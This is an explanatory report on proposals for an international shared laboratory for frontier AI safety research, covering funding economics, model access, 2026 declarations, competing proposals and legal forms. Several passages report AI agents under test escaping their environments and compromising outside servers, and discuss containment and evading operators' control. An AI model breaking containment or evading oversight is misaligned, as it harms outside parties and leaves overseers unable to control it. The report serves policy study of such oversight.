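# International shared laboratories for frontier AI safety research: governance, access, membership and withdrawal

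## What a shared laboratory is, and why one is proposed for AI safety

A shared laboratory is a research facility that several states fund and govern together under one set of rules. The best-known example is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which a group of European governments founded in 1954. Another is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France. The founding states usually write the rules into a treaty, called the convention, and send representatives to a council, which makes the laboratory's highest-level decisions. The host state is the country where the laboratory is located.

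Since 2022, researchers and policy institutes have proposed a laboratory of this kind for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some want it to build such models, while others want it to do only AI safety research, which covers measuring, preventing and containing harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. People use the label "CERN for AI" for both kinds of proposal.

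### Laboratories, inspectorates, panels and networks

Governments can cooperate on a risky technology without building a shared laboratory. They can set up an inspectorate to check whether states or companies keep to agreed rules. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities to verify that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Governments can also appoint a scientific assessment panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reads and summarises existing research. AI already has such a panel, the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which dates from 2025 (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

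A network of national institutes is looser than a shared laboratory. Each government keeps its own staff, budget and law, and the institutes compare methods and results, as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science do.

A shared laboratory differs from all of these in that its members own research equipment together and employ people to do new research with it. This joint ownership makes it hard to govern. A state that leaves a network keeps its own institute, but one that leaves a laboratory has a claim on the buildings, machines and data it paid for jointly with others, or still owes money towards them.

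The four can work side by side. An inspector checking whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold needs a reliable test, which someone has to develop first. The London policy institute Chatham House therefore treats a CERN-like body for AI safety research as a possible complement to standards bodies, treaties and national regulation. It also warns that the IAEA, the IPCC or the International Civil Aviation Organization may be better templates.

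### Why states pool their money

The simplest reason to share a laboratory is cost. According to Chatham House, over 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories helped design and build CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, over a decade. Most of the cost of such a machine is fixed. The members have to pay it before the first experiment, and it hardly changes with the number of countries whose scientists use the machine.

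Another reason is that the results benefit everyone. Published safety research is close to what economists call a public good, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep anyone from using. According to Chatham House, the laboratory's supporters argue that profit-driven companies may supply too few benchmarks for the robustness of models, auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful biases. The harms also cross borders. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, argues that governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from misuse of powerful AI, or from loss of control over it, unless they cooperate with other governments.

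Those who benefit from a public good are tempted to let others pay for it. Suppose a laboratory costs 100 million euros a year and its published results are worth 30 million a year to each of ten states. No state will build it alone, because it would pay 100 million to gain 30 million. If all ten share the cost equally, each pays 10 million and comes out 20 million ahead. But if one state stays outside while the other nine go ahead, it gains 30 million without paying anything, which is 10 million more than it would gain by joining.

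With *n* members, each has a net gain of 30 − 100/*n*, which is positive when there are at least four. With exactly four, each member has a reason to stay, because the project would end if it left. The remaining three would each be paying 33 for a benefit of 30. With five or more, any one member could leave and keep the results, because the rest would still gain by continuing. Without rules to prevent this, the arrangement tends to shrink to a small group that pays for everybody. Conventions counter this with binding contributions, limits on withdrawal, and benefits reserved for members.

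That last remedy is awkward for AI safety. A laboratory could keep its results for members, but a country is safer when developers in other countries also use a good containment method, so keeping the method secret would defeat much of the laboratory's purpose. Members would need other privileges, such as access to models and computers, jobs for their researchers, and a vote.

The argument from fixed costs also applies only partly to AI. A partly built particle accelerator can't do a proportionate share of the physics, whereas computing clusters can be built up in units. Chatham House points out that this modularity could let an AI laboratory grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects. It also lets a single state buy a modest cluster and do some useful work on it, so the case for pooling in AI needs reasons beyond the price of one large machine.

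### What a university or a small state lacks

Computing power is one of four things in short supply. Chatham House expects a safety laboratory to need its own data centres, networks and high-performance computers, and describes the specialised chips as undersupplied. A shared facility could also bring in researchers from countries with little computing power.

Access to frontier models is scarcer, because companies own them. *Beyond the binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes model weights as the parameters that define how a model behaves. These parameters are numbers stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Structured access means letting outsiders study a model under set conditions without giving them its weights. For example, a developer might let approved researchers run experiments over a secure connection while the weights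 stay on its own servers.

Leading companies have promised selected researchers some kind of access, but Chatham House doubts that voluntary promises are worth much without a legal duty behind them. Governments can also block access. For a time the Trump administration stopped US companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. It lifted the block only in October 2026, as CNA reported in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The institute's access depended on a US government decision even though it is a state body of a close ally. Universities have even less bargaining power, but a laboratory representing fifteen or twenty governments might have more, and Chatham House sees brokering access as the role such a body could be uniquely placed to fill.

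A laboratory for dangerous models needs secure premises because models can be stolen or leaked, and can also escape on their own. Some evaluation work may require the ability to copy a model, and a leaked copy harms the company that built it and spreads the model before anyone has tested it properly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. Few university departments could credibly offer protection against either theft or escape.

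The last shortage is of people. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist who supports a CERN for AI, has called it a "beacon" that would attract talent from around the world. Chatham House is less sure, because researchers may not want to work in a public body that knows less than the companies do about the best systems. It says the laboratory would have to offer terms that can compete with private industry. Another worry is that safety researchers who move to an international campus would no longer work beside the people who train the models, and may take longer to notice problems.

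Of these four shortages, lack of access should trouble a founder most. Governments can buy chips, construct a secure building and raise salaries, but they cannot buy access to a model if its owner, or its owner's government, refuses. A safety laboratory that builds no frontier models would depend on what companies choose to tell it, unless a law required them to tell it more. It could still begin with research into how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, which, as Chatham House notes, may not require the latest models.

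The same assessment makes the wider objection that much of AI safety is not laboratory work. CERN does mostly fundamental science, but whether an AI system does harm often depends on who uses it and for what, and some risks appear only after a company has put a product on the market. This is a good reason not to expect one institution to deal with AI risk as a whole, but a weaker reason to oppose a laboratory with a narrow task, such as finding out whether a model can evade its operators' control.

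### Where things stand at the end of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, governments and scientists issued three joint texts on international control of frontier AI, none of which establishes a laboratory.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the earliest call on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. The version that the President of the Republic of Finland published, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 signatories at its launch. They were Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and leaders and ministers of 20 countries, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United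 Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories, as Stanciuc (2026) observed in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

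Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), so he has an inspectorate in mind. The passage about scientific capacity comes closer to describing a laboratory, since countries without their own evaluators could share some, but the signatories do not say how they would provide this capacity. As Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out, the Call is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds.

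Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch thought the call for a worldwide agreement was too timid. He objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that such an agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, and that the EU and the US could already enforce existing laws against them. His objection about time also applies to a laboratory that needs a founding treaty.

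The scientists' open letter followed on 13 October. dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the textbook author Stuart Russell. They make three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models capable of cyberattacks should adopt high-assurance containment at once, and should by default air-gap these models, that is, cut them off from outside networks.
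- Governments and experts should establish an international body to standardise best practice for alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and for kinds of containment that allow more outside access than an air gap does. The body would also record containment failures.
- Developers should have to report such failures to the body, which would eventually make them public.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents are mainly engineering failures and not a sign of existential risk, CNA reported. The signatories concede part of this. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* describes some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Their proposal would still be useful, because a body that spreads good containment practice would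 help prevent ordinary carelessness too. But a standards body needs a source for its methods, and the second recommendation depends on research that someone has to do. If air-gapping becomes the norm, outsiders who want to study these models will also need isolated premises.

The newest of the three texts is the Paris Declaration of 9 November, which the Élysée, the French presidency, published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies signed it, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments are those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

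The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Developers that signed also promise to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate", and install mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. On incidents, the signatories commit only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

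Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the September Call and the Paris Declaration. The two lists together contain 24 countries, which are the obvious candidates for founding members of a safety laboratory. But signing a statement costs a government nothing, so the lists are weak evidence that these countries would pay for one.

The United States has shown little interest in arrangements of this kind, including a proposed G7 working group that would have required far less of its members than a laboratory would. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, tried in September and October to set up the group to test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that the United States had refused to join the other six members in a joint statement. An unnamed White House official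 called the plan vague and worried about bureaucracy. France planned to try again in December, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which cited Politico Europe.

The United States has chosen bilateral talks with China. Senior US and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety ahead of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, The Straits Times reported. After the summit, the US announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios (September 2026). These arrangements let the two rivals warn each other but involve no joint research.

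European governments have been backing industry. On 3 December the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Dutch prime minister announced that eight large companies, among them Airbus, Siemens and Mistral AI, would work together on AI projects, including European computing capacity for advanced models (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026). Macron said Europe could win the AI race. Computers like those planned could also be used for safety research if someone reserved time on them for it.

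### What a founding agreement has to settle

Governments that decided to found a safety laboratory could draw on the conventions of CERN, ITER and other bodies, but they could not copy everything. A state that leaves CERN cannot take the accelerator with it, but a state that left an AI laboratory might keep a copy of the model weights, and its former partners would find it very hard to prove that it had. With that difference in mind, the founders would have to agree on the following.

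- What is the laboratory for? Does it do safety research only, or does it also build frontier models?
- Which legal form does it take, and how soon can it start work in that form?
- How much does each member pay, may it pay in equipment or computing time, and does a larger payment bring more votes?
- Who may use the models and the computers, and who gets to see the results?
- Which states may join later, and on what terms? Do companies get any place in it?
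- How does a member withdraw, how long must it wait, and what does it still owe afterwards?
- On what grounds may the other members suspend or expel one of their number?
- If the members close the laboratory, who gets the buildings and the data, and who makes sure that no copies of the weights survive?

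## The proposals for an international AI laboratory

People who call for a "CERN for AI" may have quite different institutions in mind. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts behind the label and finds no agreement on the institution's form or purpose. The proposals can be sorted by what the laboratory would produce. Some writers want it to produce only research that makes other people's models safer. Others want it to build models, but disagree about who should own them: the European Union, a group of middle powers (states with substantial research capacity but no leading frontier AI developer), or the great powers.

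### Safety research only

An early proposal, from the university institute Stanford HAI (2022), was for a Multilateral AI Research Institute based at an established academic institution. It would run a laboratory on site and help researchers elsewhere to collaborate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described it as a US proposal in an exploratory phase that might become a safety project or even develop frontier AI.

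"International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposes an AI Safety Project devoted solely to safety research. Modeled on CERN and ITER, it would have large-scale computing, engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with the companies that own them. Its researchers would study how to measure a model's reliability and dangerous capabilities, train models to limit those capabilities, and run the finished models securely.

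Ho and colleagues see safety research as a public good that is underfunded by default, and a shared site as a way for many parties to contribute. They also expect information to travel faster when researchers work together, and think the Project's standing and equipment might attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else.

They expected a small group to start the laboratory because people around the world judge AI risk so differently. The group would consist of the US and British governments, companies trying to build very advanced AI, and civil society organisations. Membership would have to widen later so that developers elsewhere took notice of the results. By the end of 2026, US participation looked doubtful, since the US government had refused even a joint statement on a G7 working group.

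To discourage free-riding, the Project would divide its results. It would publish whatever bears on safety, while members would jointly own other commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. This avoids withholding a good containment method from countries that need it. But a laboratory that does only safety research may invent little else that anyone would pay for, so the reward for joining could be small.

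Five of the eleven co-authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one of them as a contractor. The Project would need these companies' models, and the paper names model access as one of the Project's two main difficulties, along with the diversion of researchers from the companies.

Chatham House defines safety more broadly. Its laboratory would study the full range of harms that AI systems can cause, and a representative sample of humanity could help to decide which harms to include. Chatham House names no founding states, but it uses CERN's membership as a template because a body that answers to many governments is harder for any one government or company to control. Some of the people it cites are more enthusiastic, including the computer scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks such a laboratory could take safety research beyond what any single firm or nation can do. Chatham House worries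 that big technology companies, which have more money and expertise, would capture the laboratory, and that it could be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

In *A Joint International AI Lab*, written for CIGI, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) consider more hazardous work and look for lessons in Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the deadliest pathogens. They discuss how the AI laboratory would keep sensitive research from leaking and how it would respond if advanced AI development threatened global security. Biosafety Level 4 laboratories are in one respect a better precedent for AI than CERN, because someone who smuggles out a virus sample can grow more of it, much as someone who copies model weights has the model.

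They compare their laboratory with an "AGI Manhattan Project", a national effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economic activities. The comparison makes it hard to class their laboratory as safety-only, because a government tempted to build AGI by itself would be unlikely to accept a testing site as a substitute.

### Trustworthy models for Europe

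*CERN for AI*, written by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a laboratory that would both do safety research and train large models. It followed Ursula von der Leyen's call for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The laboratory's core mission would be trustworthy AI, which the paper treats as an unsolved scientific problem that Europe can't leave to regulation or foreign companies.

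Much of their argument is about the variety of research approaches. They say that most AI companies copy one another's strategies because few can afford to stake their money on an approach that may fail. If the common approach can't produce a trustworthy system, all the companies fail. If each line of research had a one-in-five chance of success, five companies following the same line would have a one-in-five chance between them. With five teams on five independent lines, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

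So they want between three and ten research programmes under one management. Their examples are:

- neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules;
- systems that come with a mathematical proof that they can't act outside specified limits;
- "bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning, so that their behaviour stays predictable;
- mechanistic interpretability, which traces how a model's internal patterns produce its answers, and which seems to need a lot of computing power to get much further.

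Juijn and colleagues favour a shared laboratory because Europe's existing programmes are too small and scattered. In one of them, 16 EU countries were training models in their own languages on a total budget of less than 100 million euros. The new laboratory's members would be EU states at first, and like-minded countries outside the EU could join later. It would have a staff of 3,000 and about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips on one to five sites, and would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. Juijn and colleagues oppose giving every country its own site, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data at very high speed.

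The plan would use the same computers both to run a variety of programmes and to compete with leading companies on scale. Juijn and colleagues calculated that 40,000 superchips on one site would be enough to match the models those companies were then developing. If ten programmes shared 200,000 superchips equally, each would have 20,000, so they couldn't all compete at that scale at once. Three or four programmes could, but the laboratory would lose some of the benefit of trying different approaches.

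### Frontier models for the middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) starts from a concern about national sovereignty. Its 29 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, who had also co-written the paper that proposed the AI Safety Project, and Holger Hoos. It argues that middle powers, which it calls "bridge powers", must choose between dependency and weakness. Countries that rely on American or Chinese models may lose access to them, hand over sensitive data, or take on values that others trained into them, while countries that avoid foreign models may fall behind economically and militarily.

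Loss of access became a real problem in 2026. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, and the company had to disable both. Anthropic and OpenAI also delayed the wide release of their newest models under pressure from the administration. This appeared to surprise other countries and led to EU-US talks about access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026).

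Abecassis and colleagues argue against relying on open models, whose weights anyone can download. They concede that some open models trail closed ones by only three months in certain capabilities, though elsewhere in the same memo they put the lag at more than six. They object that licences may forbid military use, and that governments will probably stop companies from releasing weights once open models become dangerous enough. Countries that had relied on open models would then fall further behind.

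The proposals' case for pooling money depends on the difference between training a model and using it. The cost of use rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. The cost of training is the same however many people use the model. If training costs *F* and serving one user costs *c*, a country with *u* users pays *F* + *cu* alone, but only *F*/*n* + *cu* as one of *n* equal partners. This fixed cost is a reason to share beyond the price of the computers, because a country that pays for only a tenth of a frontier training run gets a weaker model that may find few users.

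It is less clear that the middle powers have enough resources to pool. According to Epoch AI, a research institute whose figures Abecassis and colleagues reproduce, the G7 countries other than the United States had AI computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000, nearly fourteen times as much. Abecassis and colleagues expect five planned EU "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each to narrow the gap by 2027, and they point to DeepSeek and Mistral, two companies that came close to the frontier with less money. However, they acknowledge in a note that American companies would sell most of the chips, so the partnership would end one kind of dependence on the United States but still rely on it for hardware.

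Their evidence on talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who emigrated long ago, so it doesn't measure how many would move.

The Blueprint names no member countries. It describes a few core facilities, fewer than there are members, with founding members at the centre and research partners around them. Members would keep oversight but leave daily decisions to appointed leaders. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even if the partnership never reached the frontier, it would have brought researchers home and left its members with datasets and computers.

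Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Airbus for AI*, agree about the problem but think that CERN is the wrong institution to copy. They argue that publicly funded laboratories have good computers but no venture capital, little skill in developing products and too many separate research agendas, and that the models they train go largely unused. Even private champions such as France's Mistral struggle. In July 2025 its chatbot had less than 4 per cent of the French market, while ChatGPT had about 80 per cent worldwide. Tan and colleagues would rather copy Airbus, the aircraft manufacturer that European governments created to compete with Boeing.

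The proposed "Public AI Company" would bring together national organisations from Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and other middle powers. A country could send a private firm, such as Mistral or Canada's Cohere, or a public laboratory, such as Japan's RIKEN. The organisations would share the work of pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and sell the result through one service. Each would then adapt the model to its own language and run it in its own data centres.

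Tan and colleagues argue that a consortium is needed because national firms and laboratories compete for markets, money and prestige, and won't combine unless governments bring them together. They want to start with four laboratories and at first sell access to existing open models instead of training an expensive new one. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) reports that a team is already working with partners on the first steps.

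A commercial consortium has a membership problem that CERN doesn't have, because companies can be bought. Tan and colleagues mention the Finnish firm Silo, which used publicly funded supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD acquired it. If a national organisation in the consortium were acquired in the same way, a foreign company would own one of the partners even though no state had left.

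A version of the Airbus idea in the Taipei Times (2025) would have the laboratory give its base models away as open-source infrastructure. The models would spread widely, but members would be paying for models that every other country could download for free. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders decide whether to give the models away, but assume for illustration that members will license them.

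### Projects for the great powers

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory instead of racing each other. Both governments think that whoever wins the race will dominate the other, and Goldstein and Salib compare the dangers to those of the nuclear arms race. If both countries owned the same laboratory, neither would need to beat the other. But each would have to trust the other not to copy the model weights and continue development in secret, and of all possible partners, these two have the most reason to suspect each other.

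In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill weighs the case for and against developing AGI through an international project, then describes the version he thinks best, a coalition of democracies. He attaches a draft treaty in plain English because most proposals on this scale stay very general. He calls the note work in progress and doesn't plan to take the research further.

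TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* makes the most drastic proposal, a Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only advanced AI facility in the world. High-risk research and development would be illegal anywhere else, so the shared laboratory would replace private companies in this field instead of competing with them.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage uses an analogy to explain the appeal of combining forces. In the analogy, laws or mistrust keep builders apart, so one person has to put up each building alone, without enough time or expertise, while respected architects warn that a mistake could kill everyone. A team would build something safer. Brundage isn't sure that his "CERN for AI" is the right overall plan. His analogy also assumes that somebody should put up the building, which supporters of a ban would dispute.

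### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it would produce | Members | Scale | Withdrawal rules in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Safety research | US, Britain, companies and civil society first; many more later | Comparable to CERN or ITER; no figures | None |
| Safety-only "CERN for AI" (Chatham House) | Safety research, benchmarks, auditing tools | Many states, none named | Own data centres; no figures | None |
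| Joint international laboratory (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Research on highly advanced AI under tight security | Several countries | High-containment facility | Unconfirmed |
| European "CERN for AI" (Juijn and colleagues) | Trustworthy AI, including large models | EU states first; like-minded countries later | 200,000 superchips, one to five computing sites, 3,000 staff | Unconfirmed |
| Multinational partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Frontier models | Middle powers, none named | A few core facilities and pooled national computers | None |
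| Public AI Company (Tan and colleagues) | Frontier models and a commercial service | Ten named countries and other middle powers | Four laboratories at first | Unconfirmed |
| US-China laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | Frontier AI | United States and China | One leading laboratory | Unconfirmed |
| Coalition project (Forethought) | AGI | Democracies | One international project | Unconfirmed; includes a draft treaty |
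| MAGIC (TIME) | All high-risk advanced AI | Multilateral | The world's only such facility | Unconfirmed |

Three of these texts give no withdrawal rules. The omission matters less for the two safety-only laboratories, which are early sketches, because a state that left could still read the published results. It matters more in the Blueprint, where the members would own a frontier model together. Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether the partnership would license its models, run them centrally or release them, and the effect of leaving depends on that choice. A former member would lose access to a model that the partnership ran centrally, but could keep using one whose weights were public.

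### Would a model-building laboratory speed up the race?

Critics can object that a laboratory that trains frontier models adds another competitor to a race that is already too fast. The objection applies most directly to the plans for middle powers. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to reach the frontier and perhaps overtake it, and they list stronger military capabilities as one of the benefits.

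They reply that a publicly owned partnership need not chase profit or market share, so it could put its effort into making models trustworthy. It would also compete with companies for scarce researchers, many of whom are uneasy about how the companies work, which could push the companies to behave better. Ho and colleagues discuss a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a separate institution that would develop or acquire advanced AI and share it. Their more speculative reply is that a neutral coalition with strong technology of its own might calm a race between great powers, because falling behind would have less serious consequences.

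These replies depend on the laboratory doing well. If its models stay far behind the leading ones, it adds little competitive pressure, but its members still depend on foreign models and the companies have no reason to imitate it. If it catches up, the leading companies and governments have another rival to stay ahead of. Good intentions might make the laboratory a more careful competitor, but they don't remove that pressure.

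Ho and colleagues also warn that a system strong enough to defend against dangerous AI would itself be dangerous in the wrong hands, and that a broad coalition would find it hard to share the benefits without spreading the risk. They suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, which is hard to reconcile with the military benefits in the Blueprint.

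The great-power plans would address the objection by removing competitors. A joint US-China laboratory would merge the two main rivals if both gave up their separate programmes, and MAGIC would outlaw all other projects. A coalition of democracies would end some competition among its members but leave China outside. All of these plans need far more agreement than the dialogue between Washington and Beijing offers, and a worldwide monopoly would also need inspectors who could find illegal projects.

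Supporters of model-building can argue, with good reason, that a safety-only laboratory would depend on the few companies that own frontier models, any of which can refuse access. These companies would be its most important suppliers under Porter's five forces, a business checklist of rivals, newcomers, substitutes, customers and suppliers that RAND suggests using to test each concept. A laboratory that trains its own models can study them without anyone's permission, and its researchers can watch problems appear during training.

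That is a real advantage, but frontier training is an expensive way to get it, and the laboratory would mainly learn about its own models. Ho and colleagues think that researchers can develop many evaluations through an API, which lets them query a model without seeing its weights. Researchers do need the weights to study a model's internals, but older models may be enough for that. The large budgets in the model-building plans therefore make more sense as spending on sovereignty than on safety.

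The two camps also overlap. Bengio put his name to both kinds of proposal, and Ho and colleagues think that a model-building Collaborative could grow into a leading safety project if it received extra resources. It would be harder for a neutral safety laboratory to start building models, because companies that had given it access to their own models might well withdraw that access once it began to compete with them.

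### An inspectorate instead of a laboratory

Some critics think the world lacks enforcement and that governments should copy the IAEA rather than CERN. The most radical version of this view, published in Persuasion, is a call for an international ban on superintelligent AI. Its premise is that AI capabilities are growing much faster than researchers' ability to understand and control them, and that no technical solution is in sight. If that is right, a laboratory for alignment research would come too late.

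Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, made a milder proposal in July 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, he wants an international watchdog run by independent technical experts and funded by the leading AI companies. The companies would submit new models for up to 30 days of testing before release, and the watchdog could coordinate a slowdown in an emergency. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers.

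The critics are right that enforcement is weak. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the news agency Report. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

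Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues that AI is too young for regulation and that an international research body has the best chance of detecting its risks. This position was easier to defend in 2024, before AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies. After those incidents, governments no longer need a research programme to learn that containment can fail.

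A better reply is that AI inspectors would lack a reliable test. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but there is no agreed quantity to measure in AI. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model calls for extra caution, but there is no common benchmark, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). An inspectorate founded now would have to adopt the companies' own tests, and Hassabis's 30 days would be too short to develop better ones.

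Even a ban would require research on how to verify compliance. Ho and colleagues point out that states may refuse to join strict agreements because they fear that others will cheat or that inspectors will steal their secrets. A shared laboratory could invent and test automated monitoring, which might one day let inspectors check a large training run without exposing those secrets. It could do this even if the pessimism about alignment in Persuasion is correct.

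A laboratory is also easier to found than an inspectorate because it can open with whichever governments are willing. An inspectorate achieves little unless the countries with frontier developers accept it, and Ho and colleagues note that negotiations on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention failed. But a laboratory can't stop a company from releasing a model, even if it shows that the model is dangerous.

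The Korea Times article proposes starting with a slowdown in AI development, to allow time for checks for secret projects, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities and joint monitoring of incidents. A safety laboratory could assess the capabilities and help with methods for detecting secret projects. If there is no slowdown, the laboratory's tests will still be useful to national regulators, but it will have to keep them up to date with models that change every few months.

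### Taking researchers away from the companies

A safety laboratory would also compete for researchers. Like Chatham House, Ho and colleagues worry that it would draw researchers away from the systems they are trying to make safe. Ho and colleagues add that a company needs staff who know enough to recognise a danger.

How much harm this does depends on where the recruits come from. Suppose that a share *s* of the laboratory's researchers leave company safety teams and nobody replaces them, while the rest come from other fields. Suppose also that a researcher's work counts as 1 in a company and *w* in the laboratory. Hiring 100 people then adds 100*w* at the laboratory and removes 100*s* from the companies, so there is a net gain whenever *w* is greater than *s*. If four in ten recruits come from the companies, there is a net gain as long as researchers are more than 40 per cent as useful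 in the laboratory as in a company. The loss is smaller if companies refill the posts. However, this calculation leaves out experience, and the first people hired might be the ones the companies would find hardest to replace.

The laboratory could also recruit academics and people leaving AI companies. Juijn and colleagues report that academics have been moving to companies largely because universities can't give them enough computing power to test their ideas. A laboratory with large computers could keep some of them in public research. Other researchers are leaving the companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, complaining that the industry disregards the danger that AI could destroy humanity. He is only one person, but a public laboratory would give researchers like him somewhere to continue their work.

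Ho and colleagues suggest dual appointments or advisory roles, so that company researchers could work for the Project without leaving their jobs. This would keep expertise in the companies and bring knowledge of current models into the laboratory. It would also put people who are paid by a developer and owe it confidentiality inside the laboratory that studies its models. Chatham House fears that companies would gain too much influence there. A laboratory could reduce the conflict by keeping dual appointees off evaluations of their own employer's models, but those evaluations would then lose the knowledge of the people most familiar with the models.

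## Legal forms and the time it takes to found a laboratory

A laboratory with legal personality can own computers, employ people, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Those contracts might give a company researcher a dual appointment or commit the laboratory to keeping a developer's model secret. Without legal personality, the laboratory has to act through its members or a host institution, who then carry the risk. Some international bodies also have immunity, so national courts can't hear cases against them and police can't search their premises without the body's consent.

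Governments that do research together have mostly used five forms.

| Form | Who signs contracts and employs staff | Immunity | Whom an injured party can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation (CERN, ITER) | The organisation | Yes | The organisation, usually before arbitrators or a staff tribunal |
| National company (European XFEL) | The company | No | The company, in national courts |
| EU joint undertaking (EuroHPC) | The undertaking | Yes, as an EU body | The undertaking, in the EU's courts or those its contracts name |
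| Renewable joint project (Halden) | The host institute | None of its own | The host institute, or whichever party caused the harm |
| Network | Each member institute | None of its own | Each member institute, under its own country's law |

### Treaty organisations

CERN and ITER are international organisations, so they are largely outside the national law of the countries they work in. A CERN physicist with a complaint about her contract takes it to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, not to a Swiss or French labour court. Suppliers generally accept arbitration of disputes.

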